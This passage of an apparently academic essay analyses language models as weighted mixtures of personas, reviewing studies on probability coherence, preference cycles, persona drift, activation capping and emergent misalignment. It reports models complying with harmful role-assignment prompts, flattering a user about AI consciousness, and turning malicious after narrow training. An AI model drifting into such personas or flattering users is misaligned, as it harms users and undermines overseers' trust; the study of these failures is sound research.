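The models' direct verdicts often disagreed with the verdicts based on the rule. In the domain of selective reporting of results, GPT 5.1 was right only in its direct verdict 384 times and only in its rule-based verdict 11 times. In the domain of departures from the planned treatment, it was right only in its rule-based verdict 196 times and only in its direct verdict 91 times. The rule also did better in that domain for eight of the other nine models.

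A majority's verdict can conflict with its own premises in this way even when every reviewer is consistent, so the result fits fixed weights, unlike the failures on negation. Error could also explain it, because one wrong answer about a premise can change the verdict that follows from it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether human reviewers split in the way the discursive dilemma requires on the trials where the models' verdicts diverge.

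### Probabilities that do not add up

If a model's personas are coherent and their weights are fixed, the probabilities of its answers are coherent too. Li and colleagues measured how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average gap was 0.29 when they used the probability of the first token and 0.12 when the model wrote its probabilities out. Jev, a model that returns its own probabilities for decisions, had a gap of only 0.06. But when exactly one of three labels had to apply to a text, Jev's probabilities for the three added up to 0.14 more than 1. This looks like a bias towards saying yes to each label, which coherent personas with fixed weights could not produce.

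Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a more demanding rule on seven current models. Suppose a machine has a fault in either the pump or the valve, and we want to know whether an alarm will sound. By the law of total probability,

P(alarm) = P(pump) × P(alarm | pump) + P(valve) × P(alarm | valve).

Potash gave models records such as inspection logs or the past accuracy of news sources, then asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. Across 90 sets of such questions, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from what their other answers implied by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap about four times as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's when measured in log odds, Potash's main scale.

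Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from stable incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps tended to stay on the same side of zero for a given question, so averaging would not help.

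The models almost always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possible faults add up to 1. One would expect this combination of results from averaging the stated probabilities of consistent personas. In the following invented example, two personas disagree about which part is faulty and about which fault sets off the alarm.

| | Pump is faulty | Alarm sounds if it is the pump | Alarm sounds if it is the valve | Alarm sounds |
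|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Persona 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Each persona obeys the law of total probability, but the averages do not, even though the average probabilities of the two faults still add up to 1. The first three averages imply that the alarm has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, while the average direct answer is 0.82. As in the example of Daniel, Fang and the horse, this mismatch arises because a plain average does not give more weight to whichever persona expected the fault in question.

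So averages of stated probabilities can be incoherent even with fixed weights, although the probabilities of the answers themselves cannot. But error is still the more likely cause in Potash's study, because each question has an exact answer that follows from the records, which leaves little room for opinion. The models came very close to that answer on most questions that stated all the numbers, and did worst when the target combined several linked claims and the evidence was only verbal. Within every model, larger gaps between answers also went with less accurate answers, though Potash notes that some of this relation is unavoidable, since two answers far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

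Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. A model's answers were also no more coherent when it reasoned longer about one wording of a question than about another.

The results also depend on how much deviation a test allows. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports that no model had exactly coherent conditional beliefs in more than 0.2% of cases. But a model failed this test if it broke any of four inequalities by more than one part in a hundred million, a standard no person would meet either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models (2025)* describes earlier work by Zhu and Griffiths in which GPT-4's probability judgments broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people's do. If an individual person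 makes these errors, we don't need a mixture of personas to explain them in a model.

### Forecasts and arbitrage

Forecasts are a useful test of consistency because nobody knows the right answers yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 0.5 probability of winning and a 0.6 probability of losing. These become the opening prices in an imaginary market, where a trader who moves a price from *a* to *b* earns log(*b*/*a*) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)) if it does not. By moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, the trader earns about one cent whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit was at least one cent.

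They ran ten checks on several models and asked for each forecast separately. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each of five checks. Each check used 200 sets of questions from prediction markets and 300 from news articles. The last column shows whether an average of consistent personas' forecasts could fail the same check.

| Check | Markets | News | Could an average fail it? |
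|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | no |
| Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 56% | 53% | no |
| An event is no more probable than its consequence | 27% | 18% | no |
| "*p* and *q*" lies within the limits set by *p* and *q* | 24% | 23% | no |
| *p*, times *q* given *p*, equals "*p* and *q*" | 41% | 66% | yes |

Failures on the first four checks rule out an average over personas with fixed weights. They could still occur if a different persona may answer each question, or if answers vary randomly for any other reason. The model failed about as often on two wordings of the same question as on an event and its negation, although giving the same forecast for both wordings requires no logic. Much of the inconsistency therefore probably comes from forecasts that change from one query to the next, and this experiment cannot show whether personas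 or something else cause the change.

Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models were also more accurate forecasters. The correlation between a model's overall inconsistency and its forecasting error ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the measure and the set of questions. The researchers attribute part of this to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. This fits the view that inconsistency often reflects limited skill, although a model with less divided personas might also forecast better.

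Newer models rarely break the simplest rule about conjunctions. *OptimismBench (2026)* reports that Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never rated "*p* and *q*" as more probable than *p* in 50 English items, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% and Mistral Large in 10%. The same models did much worse on pairs of questions that differed only in the size of a cause, such as a dose. In 28 to 33% of cases, they gave the larger cause the smaller effect. Averaging the personas' judgments with fixed weights would produce neither failure if every persona thinks that larger causes have larger effects. The models probably learned the rules one at a time, since they avoid a famous textbook fallacy but often break an equally simple rule.

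Paleka et al. and Potash both asked every question in a separate conversation, so neither study tests the prediction that a mixture of personas becomes more consistent when one conversation covers all the questions. Asking the same linked questions both separately and in one conversation would test this and require few resources.

### Preferences in larger models

The best evidence for consistency comes from preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome, a number with some random variation that determines how often the model prefers that outcome to others.

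The fit improved with model size. Preference cycles like the one in Condorcet's puzzle became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Majority voting among a very large number of people who each rank the outcomes at random would produce them in about 9%. This is twice the earlier figure of 4.4% because a cycle can run in either direction. The largest models' choices therefore resemble those of a group whose members mostly agree, or of a single individual.

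Later studies broadly confirm this for stated preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four topics, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models (2026)* reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, where 1.000 means no cycles. Cycles are more common in some tasks, such as judging which of several long answers is better, where *LFQA-HP-1M (2026)* found violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

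These results do not show whether the preferences govern what a model does. *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)* cites Yamin and colleagues, who studied choices between real options and found only moderate coherence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making (2026)* cites a 2025 study by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. *LLMs Contain Multitudes (2026)* argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences and values, so it makes little sense to attribute them to the model itself. This argument best fits changing weights on the personas, since a context can indicate who is likely to be speaking.

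### What averaging hides

Mazeika and colleagues' method has a weak point in that it averages over the order of the options. It therefore scores a model that always picks the first option as indifferent, although each of the model's answers is decisive. All but one of the open-weight models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* had some preference for the first option.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. Every pair of principles appeared at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model and 60 sets in all. They read the probabilities directly from the first token, so random sampling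 cannot explain their results.

They tested whether each set could come from a mixture of consistent rankings with fixed weights. Such a mixture has to obey a simple inequality. If personas with 0.9 of the weight consider *x* worse than *y*, and personas with 0.8 consider *y* worse than *z*, the two groups must share at least 0.7 of the weight, and everyone in the overlap considers *x* worse than *z*. In general,

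P(*x* over *y*) + P(*y* over *z*) − P(*x* over *z*) ≤ 1.

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy this condition even though the most probable answers form a cycle, which is the discursive dilemma for rankings. The most probable answers need not form a cycle for the condition to fail, as with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5. The test can therefore distinguish a group of consistent personas that disagree with each other from a single ranking that the model applies unevenly. Wasson and colleagues also tested for the further conditions that a mixture has to meet when there are seven principles.

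Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, so at most 13 could have come from personas with complete, consistent rankings and fixed weights. In 36 sets, the model followed a single ranking at least half the time on every pair. It followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. At one level of severity, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other. The order of two options doesn't suggest a different speaker, so a bias towards one position explains this better than changing weights do. Such a bias can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If every pair follows the order of some list, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking that matches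 the list.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, the inconsistency mostly disappeared. The averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and they agreed closely with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed the mixture test in all 12 sets but passed it on the average. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found may also come partly from averaging, although their outcomes were much more varied and many of their comparisons may have been easier.

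Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predict a model's choices better than one. But their data pooled four wordings and both orders, so some of those rankings may reflect the way they asked rather than different points of view. The two studies don't contradict each other, because fitting better than a single ranking is an easier standard than fitting exactly.

Their results also allow a rough check of whether models are less consistent where authors disagree more. On average, the seven models' choices amounted to 2.8 equally weighted rankings for moral dilemmas, 2.4 for the half-lives of isotopes, 2.3 for the populations of cities and 2.0 for jokes. Moral dilemmas come first, as expected if models mix many authors' views, but jokes come last, even though tastes in jokes surely differ more than beliefs about city populations. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50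 US cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which is more likely to reflect confusion about one city than disagreement among authors.

If a model's rankings come from people, they should resemble people's rankings. Chawla and colleagues also fitted human answers to the moral dilemmas and found two main views. One, with 59% of the weight, favors protecting children and pregnant women, and the other, with 26%, favors protecting doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that resembled the first view. Gemma 3 12B had two main rankings, and neither matched either human view. Its choices could still be a mixture, but the rankings in that mixture do not resemble those of the people it learned from.

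### Incoherence as variance

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, uses "incoherence" in another sense. The researchers gave models each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, the error of the model's average answer, and variance, the error that comes from its answers differing from one another. Incoherence is variance as a share of the total error. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong option and 1 for a model whose average answer is right but whose individual answers vary.

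Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were more incoherent in this sense on questions they reasoned about for longer. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Questions that take longer reasoning are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than median reasoning were still much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate.

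A mixture of personas does not predict this increase. If each persona has a fixed answer, the probability of an answer is the total weight of the personas who would give it, however much they write first. The reasoning may reveal which persona is speaking, but it does not make the personas disagree more. Hägele and colleagues did not test the mechanism, but they suggest that small random deviations, which are a form of error, accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them.

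Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were not consistently more or less coherent. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. When Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface, larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. Giving commercial models a larger reasoning budget lowered incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference in incoherence between short and long attempts at the same question.

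Averaging several attempts worked better. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. But averaging, like taking the most frequent answer, would not remove a discursive dilemma. If a model had one, averaging more attempts would bring the variance close to zero, and the remaining error would count as bias.

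## Persona drift and the hold of the Assistant persona

Under greedy decoding, a persona with more than half the weight is in effect a dictator, so the model is as consistent as that persona. The Assistant is the obvious candidate because post-training selects and refines it and, according to Marks and colleagues, users deal mainly with that persona. Whether this protects a model from contradictions depends on how reliably the Assistant keeps more than half the weight.

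### How much weight is enough

When the program samples its answers, the Assistant needs nearly all the weight, not just a bare majority, to keep them consistent. Suppose the Assistant accepts both claims about the minimum wage and has a weight of 0.90, while the critic and the supporter have 0.05 each. If the program samples one answer to each of the three questions in separate conversations, the answers contradict each other about 18% of the time. If the Assistant has a weight of 0.99 and the other two have 0.005 each, this falls to about 2%.

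A persona can also lose weight gradually. Suppose the Assistant starts with a weight of 0.90, or odds of nine to one, and each new message is 1.2 times as likely to occur in a conversation with some other character as in one with the Assistant. By Bayes' rule, each message lowers the Assistant's weight only slightly, but the weight falls below one half after the thirteenth. Testing whether anything like this happens in real models requires some way of locating the Assistant inside the network.

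### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the characters that three open-weight chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They drew up 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and hive, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. They then processed each role in three steps.

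1. The model answered all the questions under five different instructions to play the role, which gave 1,200 responses.
2. Another language model judged whether each response was fully in character, partly in character or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group.
3. They averaged the network's internal activity over the remaining responses, keeping the fully and partly convincing ones apart. The result is a role vector, a long list of numbers that gives the role's position in the space of possible activity.

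Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Although the models' activity has thousands of dimensions, between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. In the models' replies to ordinary chat messages, however, the persona directions accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activity. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

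The main direction was much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' default replies were almost at that second end, but they were nearer the middle on the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of the fully played roles to the average default reply.

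Pushing a model's activity along this axis changed its behavior. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activity away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues fed responses from the chat version of Gemma into its base model and found nearly the same main directions in both models. That alone shows only that the base model distinguishes these characters when it reads them. But when they steered two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious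 purpose. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful human characters already in the base model.

A position on the axis doesn't measure a character's weight, though. A position halfway along could mean that two characters have equal weights, or that the model is playing one character who resembles both. The traits closest to the Assistant end, such as transparent, grounded and flexible, also describe temperament more than opinion, so two consultants who disagree about the minimum wage might have the same position. The axis is therefore better evidence about whether the model keeps the Assistant's manner than about whether it keeps the Assistant's judgments.

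### What moves a model away from the default

To study persona drift, Lu and colleagues had the three models talk to users simulated by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. The conversations covered four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the philosophy of AI. Each domain had five invented users with 20 topics each, for a total of 100 conversations per domain. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns.

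The models stayed close to their default Assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like talk and in philosophy about AI, with all three models and all three simulated users. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept a model near the Assistant persona. Models moved away when users disclosed painful feelings, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded to know what their experience was like or asked for writing in a particular voice. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen hedged at first but later, after the user had mentioned worried relatives, called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

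Lu and colleagues also found that the meaning of a user's message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

The models seem to respond mostly to the latest message, and they may drift largely because the user's messages change as the conversation goes on. In the simplest Bayesian picture, by contrast, each message would add evidence to all the earlier ones, so its content should predict the change in the model's position, and the position should depend on the whole conversation. The comparison is rough, since the axis does not measure weights. The messages in a conversation also tend to share a topic, so a therapy-like message may predict the model's position partly because similar messages came before it.

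The same responsiveness can bring a model back to the Assistant persona. In another conversation, the user first told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it gave unethical advice. After the user made several requests for explanations and practical tips, Qwen had returned to the default range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

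Some researchers use "persona drift" for the opposite movement, in which a model loses a role it was assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. They suggest that the original instruction has less influence as more text accumulates. The Assistant has an advantage because post-training has built it into the network, so it does not depend on an instruction whose influence can fade.

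A model that leaves its default Assistant persona can take on different characters. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 275 roles with ten harmless opening questions each, then followed every opening with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, but the correlation was moderate, ranging from 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

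### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues propose a way to hold a model near the default while it writes. Activation capping sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrects the network's activity whenever it falls below that minimum:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the activity at one layer of the network, *v* is a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along the axis, and *τ* is the minimum position allowed. Suppose *τ* is 5. If the position is 7, then 7 − 5 = 2, and the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, then 3 − 5 = −2, and the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the position up to 5. Activity perpendicular to *v* stays the same.

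The method worked only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several layers at once (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80). They set *τ* at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of default and role-playing responses, which is roughly the average position of a default response. They then tested the two models on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful role to elicit harmful content. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89% of the time on the three original models. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and *τ* using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

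Capping helps keep the Assistant persona in the position of dictator within the mixture. It limits how far the model can move from the Assistant's manner, but it doesn't hold the Assistant's view on any question constant. None of the four benchmarks tests whether answers to linked questions are consistent with each other.

### One Assistant or several

A later study suggests that Qwen has more than one Assistant persona to stabilize. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages. They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The axes from two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969. Similarity to the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili, and it tended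 to be lower for languages with less text on the web. Noise is unlikely to explain the Swahili figure, since the axes from two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886.

Activation capping would also work differently in each language. With a minimum taken from English, the average default reply met the minimum in English but fell below it in all 30 other languages. A cap meant to catch unusual behavior would therefore interfere with ordinary replies in those languages.

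If a different Assistant dominates in each language, then the same question in effect goes to one dictator in Swahili and another in English. That would violate systematicity, just as wording that shifts the weights does. But Yoo and colleagues measured internal directions and responses to harmful requests, and did not test whether the Assistants' judgments differ.

The personas that replace the Assistant may also be less separate from it than the mixture formula suggests. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B as the default Assistant, in four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as a writer of stories. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into features that are easier to interpret. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5%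 of samples for the Assistant and for every role. Characters in stories mostly lacked such Assistant features.

Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned role keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and content. If so, a model that slips into another role may keep many of the Assistant's judgments. Weight given to a role such as "the janitor" would then partly be weight given to the Assistant, and their judgments would not be independent.

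### Drift in current models

Lu and colleagues could study only models whose internal activity they could access, and none of these was a frontier model. Ding, Yu and colleagues (*ContextEcho*, 2026) measured drift from models' answers instead, using 57 real sessions in which people had worked with coding agents. At various points in a session, they copied the conversation, asked a question unrelated to the task, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy. A language model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default Assistant). For comparison, the same models answered the same questions after meaningless text of equal length.

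Ding and colleagues tried one session on 23 models from ten organizations, and 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. For example, a model that disclaimed any preference after the meaningless text might say after the real session that its favorite was Python. A September 2026 extension with ten sessions per model found a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are not uniformly steadier.

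Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, but the two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues looked at manner and professed preferences, and when they pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis, its scores did not recover. The size of the effect also depended on which model acted as judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.17 with the main judge but slightly negative with another judge.

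The drift that Ding and colleagues found appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a single step of the agent's work and in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth, rather than building up gradually. Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, had about the same effect as the session itself. The drift therefore looks more like a quick response to the kind of text in the context than a slow weakening of the persona.

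A reminder of about 78 tokens brought the scores back almost to the maximum. It stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, so it more or less supplied the answers that the judge scored highly. Similarly structured reminders about note-taking or unit conversion raised the scores less.

Conversations between two models tend to settle into a pattern. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of the same model debated, their replies started out similar to those of other pairs but moved towards a pattern characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, each model's replies moved towards its partner's, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 influenced its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Long conversations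 therefore do not simply spread a model's behaviour across all the characters it can play.

### How training changes the persona

Further training can change the persona in every conversation, whereas changes that arise during a conversation end with it. Researchers can track the effects of training with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced. Each vector is a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or evil. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that finding a vector requires only a description of the trait in words. The vector is the difference between the network's average activity in responses that show the trait and in responses that do not. Developers can then check whether training has moved a model along the vector, or subtract some of the vector to weaken the trait.

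The most striking changes of persona follow training on insecure code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this effect emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. After training on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, 20% of GPT-4o's answers to open questions unrelated to code were misaligned, meaning malicious or harmful. The original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

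Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, so it does not depend on post-training. This fits the idea that the model can already simulate malicious personas and that the new training raises their weight. If a malicious persona had a weight of 0.2 and the Assistant had the rest, greedy decoding would always give the Assistant's answer to a yes-or-no question, but under sampling about one user in five would get the malicious persona's answer.

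Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o for those associated with such malice. They compared the features' activity before and after training on bad advice, then tested the thousand most promising by strengthening each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment, and the one they call the "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. When a reasoning model was rewarded for bad answers, its private reasoning sometimes included a name for its new role, such as "bad boy persona".

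Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Their results suggest that training can easily move a model away from the Assistant persona and back again. Lu and colleagues give similar evidence for conversations.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Training on subtly harmful advice strengthened features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to remove a model's restrictions, and weakened those linked to refusal and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training. In Gemma 2 9B, three features each produced a different character: one wanted to be worshipped,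 one preached rigid gender roles and one wrote rallying cries for a mass movement. So when the Assistant loses weight, several different malicious personas may be able to gain it.

### Judgments during drift

Persona drift is a change in the personas' weights over time, whereas a discursive dilemma arises from the weights at a single moment and so can occur without any drift. A model that answers yes to a question before drifting and no afterwards has contradicted itself, but each answer may have come from one consistent persona.

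But the two are connected, because drift can leave the Assistant without a majority. In this invented example, a conversation first makes the Assistant less likely and then makes a persona who supports minimum wages increasingly likely. As before, *p* is the claim that minimum wages eliminate jobs and *q* is the claim that they reduce poverty. The model uses greedy decoding and answers each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

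| Stage | Assistant (accepts both) | Critic (only *p*) | Supporter (only *q*) | "Yes" to *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | yes, yes, yes |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | yes, yes, no |
| End | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20, 0.90, 0.10 | no, yes, no |

The model is consistent at the start, when the Assistant has a majority of the weight, and at the end, when the supporter does. It contradicts itself in between, when no persona has a majority. If the weight moved directly from the Assistant to the supporter, one of them would have a majority almost throughout, so a dilemma would have little chance to arise. The risk of contradiction is greatest when the Assistant loses weight to several personas that disagree with each other.

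No study described here tests whether drift makes factual or moral judgments inconsistent. Lu and colleagues measured positions on the axis and harmful behavior. Ding and colleagues asked a few factual questions, such as what 7 times 8 is, and found no effect of drift in 21 of 22 models. But almost any persona would answer these questions correctly, so the answers would not reveal a change of persona.

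Other studies measured judgments but not personas. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. After reading long political texts, GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated positions on political questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4%. Most of the change under persuasion came in the early rounds. These figures don't separate drift from ordinary persuasion.

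*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found smaller effects from changing the details of a moral scenario. Adding consequences, emotions or relationships usually made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke a rule. A shift of that size changes the most probable answer only if the model was already almost evenly divided. The added details may also be good reasons to judge the case differently.

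Both studies compared answers to the same question in different contexts, which cannot reveal a contradiction among three linked propositions. Researchers could look for such contradictions with the copying method that Ding and colleagues used. They would copy a drifting conversation at several points, put each of three linked questions to a separate copy, and record the model's position on the Assistant Axis at each point. If drift moves weight between consistent personas, contradictions should be most common partway through, when the Assistant no longer holds most of the weight and no other persona does yet.

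## Ways to make the whole consistent and what each gives up

Only a dictatorship meets all the conditions of the impossibility theorems, so any other aggregation rule that guarantees consistency has to relax one of them. List sorts the options by the condition they relax. The table applies them to the example in which the economist, the critic and the supporter have weights of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.34. In that example, separate majority votes lead to the judgments that minimum wages reduce employment (*p*) and reduce poverty (*q*), but don't do both.

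| Procedure | Condition it relaxes | Counterpart in a language model | Answers to *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide the premises first | independence | reasoning from premises to conclusion in one context | yes, yes, yes |
| Accept only what has over two thirds of the weight | completeness | answering only when nearly all samples agree | none, none, no |
| Choose the nearest consistent set | independence | an outside program that corrects the answers | yes, no, no |
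| Bring the individuals' views into line | universal domain | debate, or training that narrows the range of views | depends on how views change |

### Deciding the premises first

In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on the premises and derives its other judgments from the results, like a court that votes on each issue and then applies the law. With *p* and *q* as premises, both pass, so the group must also accept "*p* and *q*", although only the economist does. List notes that the result is always consistent if the premises are logically independent. It is also complete if the premises settle every other question on the agenda. The procedure gives up independence because the verdict on "*p* and *q*" no longer depends on how many individuals accept it.

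A language model does something similar when it works through the premises before concluding. In the study of medical reviews, deriving the verdict from the models' answers to specific questions worked better in one domain than asking for the verdict directly, but worse in another. A model can also keep its earlier answers in the context, but Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, warn that this may spread early mistakes to later answers.

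The result also depends on which propositions come first, so whoever sets the order has some control over the verdict. Members of a human group can also gain by misreporting their views. In the contract case, judge 3 could prevent a verdict of liability by pretending to believe that there was no breach. Personas have no stake in the outcome, so misreporting matters less for a language model. But users choose the order of their questions and could pick one that leads to the answer they want.

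The procedure can reach a conclusion that every individual rejects. If the three workers who each answered no to a different question had decided this way, they would have given up their pay rise although all three opposed giving it up. Similarly, a model that reasoned from the most popular answer on each premise could recommend something that none of its personas would.

The workers could avoid this by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each premise, but *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) shows that this remedy doesn't work for more complicated decisions. Suppose a journal publishes papers that meet at least two of four criteria, and three referees judge a paper as follows.

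| | Valid | Novel | Important | Clear | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee 1 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Referee 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Referee 3 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | no | no | no |

All three referees want to publish, but only one criterion has majority support. If one vote were enough for a criterion to pass, the journal would publish this paper. But it would also publish a paper that all three referees reject, if each finds only one criterion met and each picks a different one. Nehring proves that when a decision requires at least two, but not all, of four or more criteria, every rule that decides the criteria separately can overturn a unanimous conclusion, unless the rule is a dictatorship. The proof assumes that the rule respects unanimity on each criterion and never counts extra support for a criterion against it.

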